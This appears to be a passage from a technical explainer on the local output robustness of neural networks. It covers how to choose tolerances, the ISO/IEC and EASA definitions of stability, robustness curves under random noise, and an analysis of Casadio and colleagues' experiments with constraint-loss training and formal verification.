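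A draft ISO/IEC standard (2025) describes two ways to find the relevant input changes. Developers can break down the intended conditions of use, for example by dividing a self-driving car's environment into weather, lighting and road conditions. They can also examine field data, including recorded failures, which may reveal kinds of change nobody had anticipated.

Pixel changes in an image rarely correspond to a measured sensor error, so researchers usually test several radii. For this reason, the radius is a parameter in Vehicle. In its exercise, every image should pass at the smallest radius and none at the largest.

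### Why ε needs a scale

The tolerance is harder to choose because multiplying every raw score by 10 also multiplies every deviation by 10 but changes no label. The tolerances of 0.03 for ACAS Xu and 10 for Casadio and colleagues' image classifiers therefore can't be compared directly.

Dividing the worst-case deviation ω(δ) by the margin removes this problem, because scaling the outputs multiplies both by the same factor. In the network from the earlier sections, the margin at the seed is 1 and ω(0.4) is 0.4, so the ratio is 0.4. Multiplying the outputs by 10 gives the same ratio, 4/10. By the half-margin theorem, any ratio below 0.5 guarantees that the label stays the same within δ of the seed.

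Softmax confidences also depend on the scale of the logits, even though they always run from 0 to 100%. At the worked network's seed, the logits 2 and 1 give label 1 a confidence of 73%. Multiplying them by 10 raises it to more than 99.99%. Between the seed and x = 1, that confidence falls by 35 percentage points in the original network and by 99 in the scaled one, although both networks give each input the same label.

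The raw check can also fail when every logit shifts by the same amount, even though this doesn't change the confidences or the label. Subtracting the average logit from each logit cancels this shift. This step is linear, so it can be merged into the last layer without making verification harder.

In the worked network, the average-adjusted score for label 1 is half its lead over label 2. Between the seed and x = 0.5, this score rises from 0.5 to 0.625, a change of 0.125, while the raw score changes by 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the raw check passes only up to a radius of 0.5, while the adjusted check passes for every radius below 6/7, exactly the range in which the label stays the same. The match is exact here because there are only two labels and the gap between their scores never widens by much.

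### Where the tolerance can come from

One approach is to set ε to half the margin at each seed, so that passing the check also guarantees that the label stays the same. But each seed then needs its own ε, and Katz and colleagues hoped to use a single one. If only the label matters, checking it directly can prove that it is stable in cases where the ε check fails.

A better way to choose ε is to start from how the output will be used. Suppose a vehicle can tolerate a position error of 0.5 metres. If the network's error at the seed is at most 0.2 metres and the correct position changes by at most 0.1 metres within the ball, 0.2 metres remain for ε. For a classifier, ε might come from an alarm threshold. If an operator gets a warning whenever confidence falls below 60%, a seed with 85% confidence can lose up to 25 points without triggering it.

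Ducoffe gives each output its own lower and upper limit at each seed. Writing lᵢ and uᵢ for the limits on output i, the check requires

max over x in the ball and all i of: max(Nᵢ(x) − uᵢ, lᵢ − Nᵢ(x)) ≤ 0.

Setting uᵢ = Nᵢ(x0) + ε and lᵢ = Nᵢ(x0) − ε turns the left-hand side into ω(δ) − ε, so (δ, ε)-local robustness is a special case, apart from deviations of exactly ε. Separate upper and lower limits are useful when errors in one direction are more dangerous. For example, an estimate of how long an aircraft part will last might be allowed to fall by 20 hours but rise by only 5, since an overestimate could keep a worn part in service.

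ε is usually easier to choose than a Lipschitz constant. Casadio and colleagues point out that a Lipschitz constant requires a ratio of output distance to input distance, and that most applications have no natural ratio. For example, it is unclear what it would mean for label probabilities to change by at most twice the pixel distance between two images. Controllers are an exception, because engineers already use quantities such as degrees of steering per metre of position error.

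One can also report ω(δ) over a range of radii without fixing ε. Readers can then choose their own ε and find the largest radius that satisfies it. For a large network, linear bounds would give an upper curve and attacks a lower one, with the true curve between them.

Someone still has to choose the tolerance, preferably before seeing the curve, so that they don't just pick one the network happens to meet. ISO/IEC's draft requires testers to set thresholds before the assessment, based on the task, the conditions of use and existing knowledge. For tests of how outputs respond to a given change, the draft's threshold is the maximum share of test cases that may fail. A test of (δ, ε)-local robustness over many seeds therefore needs a required pass rate as well as δ and ε.

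### Robustness curves under random noise

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, plot a related curve for random changes. They build it as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the numerical inputs. The noise level σ is a multiple of each input's own standard deviation, and categories such as gender stay fixed.
2. Measure the network's mean squared error against the true answers over the whole data set.
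3. Repeat with new noise and find the error that 95% of the repetitions stay within.
4. Divide by the error without noise, and plot the result for σ from 0 to 1.

A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled. The curves tend to start flat, rise quickly, then level off. Levene and Harris fit a standard S-shaped function to them and consider two possible limits on acceptable noise: the point where the error doubles, and the "knee", where the curve bends most sharply before its steepest part. The table gives their results with noise on every numerical input.

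| Data set | σ where error doubles | σ at the knee | Error at the knee, relative to no noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cancer death rates | 0.055 | 0.408 | 17.6 |
| Flu vaccination rates | 0.073 | 0.260 | 6.8 |
| Heart disease | above 1 | 0.161 | 1.2 |
| Breast cancer | 0.303 | 0 | 0.9 |
| MNIST digits | 0.153 | 0.187 | 2.8 |

They recommend the doubling point for the first two data sets, where the network predicts a number, and the knee for the three classification tasks. The breast cancer result is a problem for this rule because its knee is at zero. The rule would therefore allow no noise, even though the error doesn't double until σ reaches 0.303.

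Levene and Harris's ranking of the five data sets depends heavily on the choice of scale. To compare curves, they remove each curve's height and keep only its shape. Cancer death rates then rank as the most robust and heart disease as the fourth. But at σ = 1, the fitted curve for cancer deaths reaches about 94 times the noise-free error, while the heart disease curve stays below twice. Dividing by the noise-free error also gives a very accurate network a large ratio, because its starting error is small. They tested the cancer network on the same 31 data points used to train it, which probably made its starting error unusually low.

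These curves are an average-case counterpart to ω(δ), so they can miss rare failures. They also measure error against the true answer, so a prediction that moves a long way towards the truth counts as an improvement. Levene and Harris define a version that compares outputs with and without noise, which is closer to (δ, ε)-local robustness, but they plot the error version.

### How standards define stability

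The ISO/IEC 24029-2 standard on formal methods for neural networks (ISO/IEC, 2023) defines stability as the extent to which a network's output "remains the same when its inputs are changed". A stability property can be either a test of whether the variation is under a threshold or a search for the largest stable region. The test matches (δ, ε)-local robustness if "variation" means the largest change in any output, and the search corresponds to finding the largest safe δ.

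The same standard defines sensitivity as the extent to which the output varies. In ISO/IEC's 2025 draft on statistical methods, by contrast, stability requires the output not to vary at all, while sensitivity is the ability to keep outputs "within a certain neighborhood" when inputs vary. Under the draft's wording, label robustness is a stability property and (δ, ε)-local robustness is a sensitivity property. A claim that a network "meets the stability requirement" is therefore ambiguous unless it includes the formula and the numbers.

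The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "stable" and "robust" in yet another way in its guidance for machine learning in aviation, a concept paper updated in March 2024. There, a stable model handles ordinary fluctuations in its inputs, such as sensor noise, and a robust one handles adverse conditions, such as snow, fog, unfamiliar inputs and deliberate attacks. A proof of (δ, ε)-local robustness for a small δ would therefore mostly count as evidence of stability. The guidance also refers to the stability of the learning algorithm, a separate property that concerns changes to the training data.

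EASA's objective on model stability mentions sensor noise but sets no δ or ε. It does require applicants to cover the whole range of conditions in which the system is meant to operate, including edge cases. Proofs around a sample of seeds can't do that unless the δ-balls around those seeds together cover the range. EASA calls formal methods promising for showing robustness but notes that they currently seem limited to local evaluations. Applicants must also recheck stability after converting the model for its final hardware, where rounding may differ.

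EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* demonstrated formal methods on a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings, and concluded that they can assess stability and robustness for some of the guidance's main objectives. Regulation is at an earlier stage. EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first proposed AI regulation in November 2025, the first of two stages, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025).

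### Training with a penalty for violations

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's predictions are on the training examples. It puts no direct limit on how far the outputs move between examples. Constraint-loss training adds such a limit as a penalty:

1. For each training example, search the ball around it for an input that violates the property as badly as possible.
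2. Compute a penalty that is zero if the property holds at that input and grows with the violation. For (δ, ε)-local robustness, it can be max(0, output change − ε).
3. Adjust the weights to reduce α × ordinary loss + β × penalty, where α and β set the balance between accuracy and robustness.

The worked network shows why the penalty helps. Its first output is y1 = 2 + h1 − 4·h2. For δ = 1 and ε = 0.5, the worst input is x = 1, where y1 has changed by 1, so the penalty is 0.5. Changing the weight on h2 from −4 to −3 halves the change at x = 1 and removes the penalty. The ordinary loss at the seed is the same with either weight, because h2 is zero there.

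The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeatedly moves each input value a small step in the direction that increases the output change, and pulls the result back whenever it leaves the ball. PGD can stop too early and miss a violation, so a trained network still needs a verifier. In the worked network, a search that starts at x = 0.3 moves to x = 0.5, where the output change is 0.5. Any small step past that point reduces the change, so the search never reaches x = 1, and the penalty is zero even though the property fails.

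### The experiment by Casadio and colleagues

Casadio and colleagues tested this training on two data sets. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of clothing in ten classes, each 28 by 28 pixels. Their version of GTSRB, a data set of German road signs, has 12,660 training and 4,170 test greyscale images in ten classes, each 48 by 48 pixels.

For the proofs they used small networks with one hidden layer of 30 ReLUs and ten outputs, clamped to lie between −100 and 100. They chose clamping because Marabou, their verifier, couldn't handle softmax. They trained four networks on each data set:

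- a baseline with the ordinary loss only,
- one with a penalty whenever the score for the correct label fell to 0.52 or below (strong classification robustness),
- one with a penalty for breaking the output property, with ε = 10,
- one with a penalty for breaking Lipschitz robustness, with L = 10.

All used an input radius of 0.1 in the L∞ norm, PGD for the search, α = 1 and β = 0.2. Marabou then checked each property on 200 test images per data set. The table gives the percentage of images for which it proved each property.

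| Data set | Training | Label robustness | Output property | Lipschitz robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Baseline | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Strong classification | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Output property | 2.0 | 65.8 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Lipschitz | 34.0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| GTSRB | Baseline | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GTSRB | Strong classification | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| GTSRB | Output property | 3.0 | 24.0 | 0 |
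| GTSRB | Lipschitz | 4.5 | 97.0 | 0 |

No whole number of images out of 200 gives 65.8%, but 131 out of 199 does, so one check may have given no result.

Training for the output property greatly increased the share of images that satisfied it but barely affected label robustness. On Fashion-MNIST, the number of label-robust images rose from three to four. Lipschitz training did better on both measures, although neither Lipschitz-trained network met its Lipschitz target at any image.

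The accuracy cost seems small, but Casadio and colleagues report accuracy only for larger versions of the networks, with 100 hidden units:

| Training | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | GTSRB accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Strong classification | 88.1% | 91.9% |
| Output property | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| Lipschitz | 86.6% | 93.1% |
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 83.5% |

Adversarial training, which minimises the ordinary loss on the worst input found in each ball, gave the best protection against attacks on the output property and on strong classification robustness. It also reduced accuracy the most, by nearly nine points on the road signs. The proofs don't include an adversarially trained network, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage would hold under verification.

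The experiment also shows that random testing can be misleading. Casadio and colleagues found no violations of the output property when they sampled inputs at random from the balls, but Marabou could prove the property for at most 0.5% of images on the baseline networks. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the inputs that move an output furthest are so rare that random sampling almost never finds them.

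### Was Lipschitz training better, or just stricter?

Casadio and colleagues conclude that training with a stronger constraint gives better results, and they recommend training for Lipschitz robustness to prove the output property. But the two training targets also differed in strictness. A Lipschitz constant of 10 limits the output change to 10 × 0.1 = 1 at the edge of the ball and to less than that inside it, while training for the output property allowed a change of 10 anywhere in the ball.

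Suppose the search finds an input at the edge where an output has moved by 8. The test allows 10, so the output penalty is zero and training with it doesn't reduce the change further. The Lipschitz penalty is 8 − 1 = 7, so training with it does. A verifier may then find an input the search missed, where the output of the network trained with the output penalty moves by 11 and the network fails. Training towards a limit of 1 leaves much more room for such errors, even if the network never reaches that limit.

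This could explain much of the gap between 65.8% and 100%. A fairer comparison would train for the output property with ε = 1, or for Lipschitz robustness with L = 100, so that both targets allow the same change at the edge of the ball. Until someone runs that comparison, the safer conclusion is that a network should be trained with a tighter tolerance than the one to be proved.

The results are also hard to interpret because a network can reduce every output change by shrinking all its logits, without changing its labels or accuracy. This could explain why the output-trained networks passed the output check far more often but gained almost no label robustness. The ordinary loss partly counteracts this shrinking, because smaller logits mean lower confidence in correct answers. Casadio and colleagues don't report margins, so we can't tell how much shrinking took place.

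Shrinking changes no labels, so Lipschitz training must have changed the network in some other way to raise label robustness from 1.5% to 34.0% on Fashion-MNIST. On the road signs, label robustness rose only from one image to nine. Each row in the table of proofs describes a single trained network, so small differences may be due to chance.

### Other ways to train for a bounded output change

Training also helped in more recent experiments, but the benefit and the loss of accuracy varied. In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, training for the property reduced accuracy, so the small loss in Casadio and colleagues' experiment may not be typical. Adversarial training helped the gliding drone's network only slightly.

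Lipschitz networks need no penalty because their design already limits the slope. The designer still has to consider the output scale, because a network whose outputs change little may also have small margins.

A third approach is to replace the attack in the training loop with a computed bound. Researchers use interval arithmetic this way to train for label robustness, and the same idea would work for outputs, with a penalty of max(0, bound on ω(δ) − ε). A zero penalty would then prove the property at that training example, apart from rounding errors and deviations of exactly ε. But loose bounds penalise networks for output changes that can't happen. For the worked network with δ = 1, interval arithmetic gives a bound of 2 when the true deviation is 1, so with ε = 0.5 the penalty would be 1.5 instead of 0.5. Training might then flatten the outputs more than the property requires and reduce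 accuracy.
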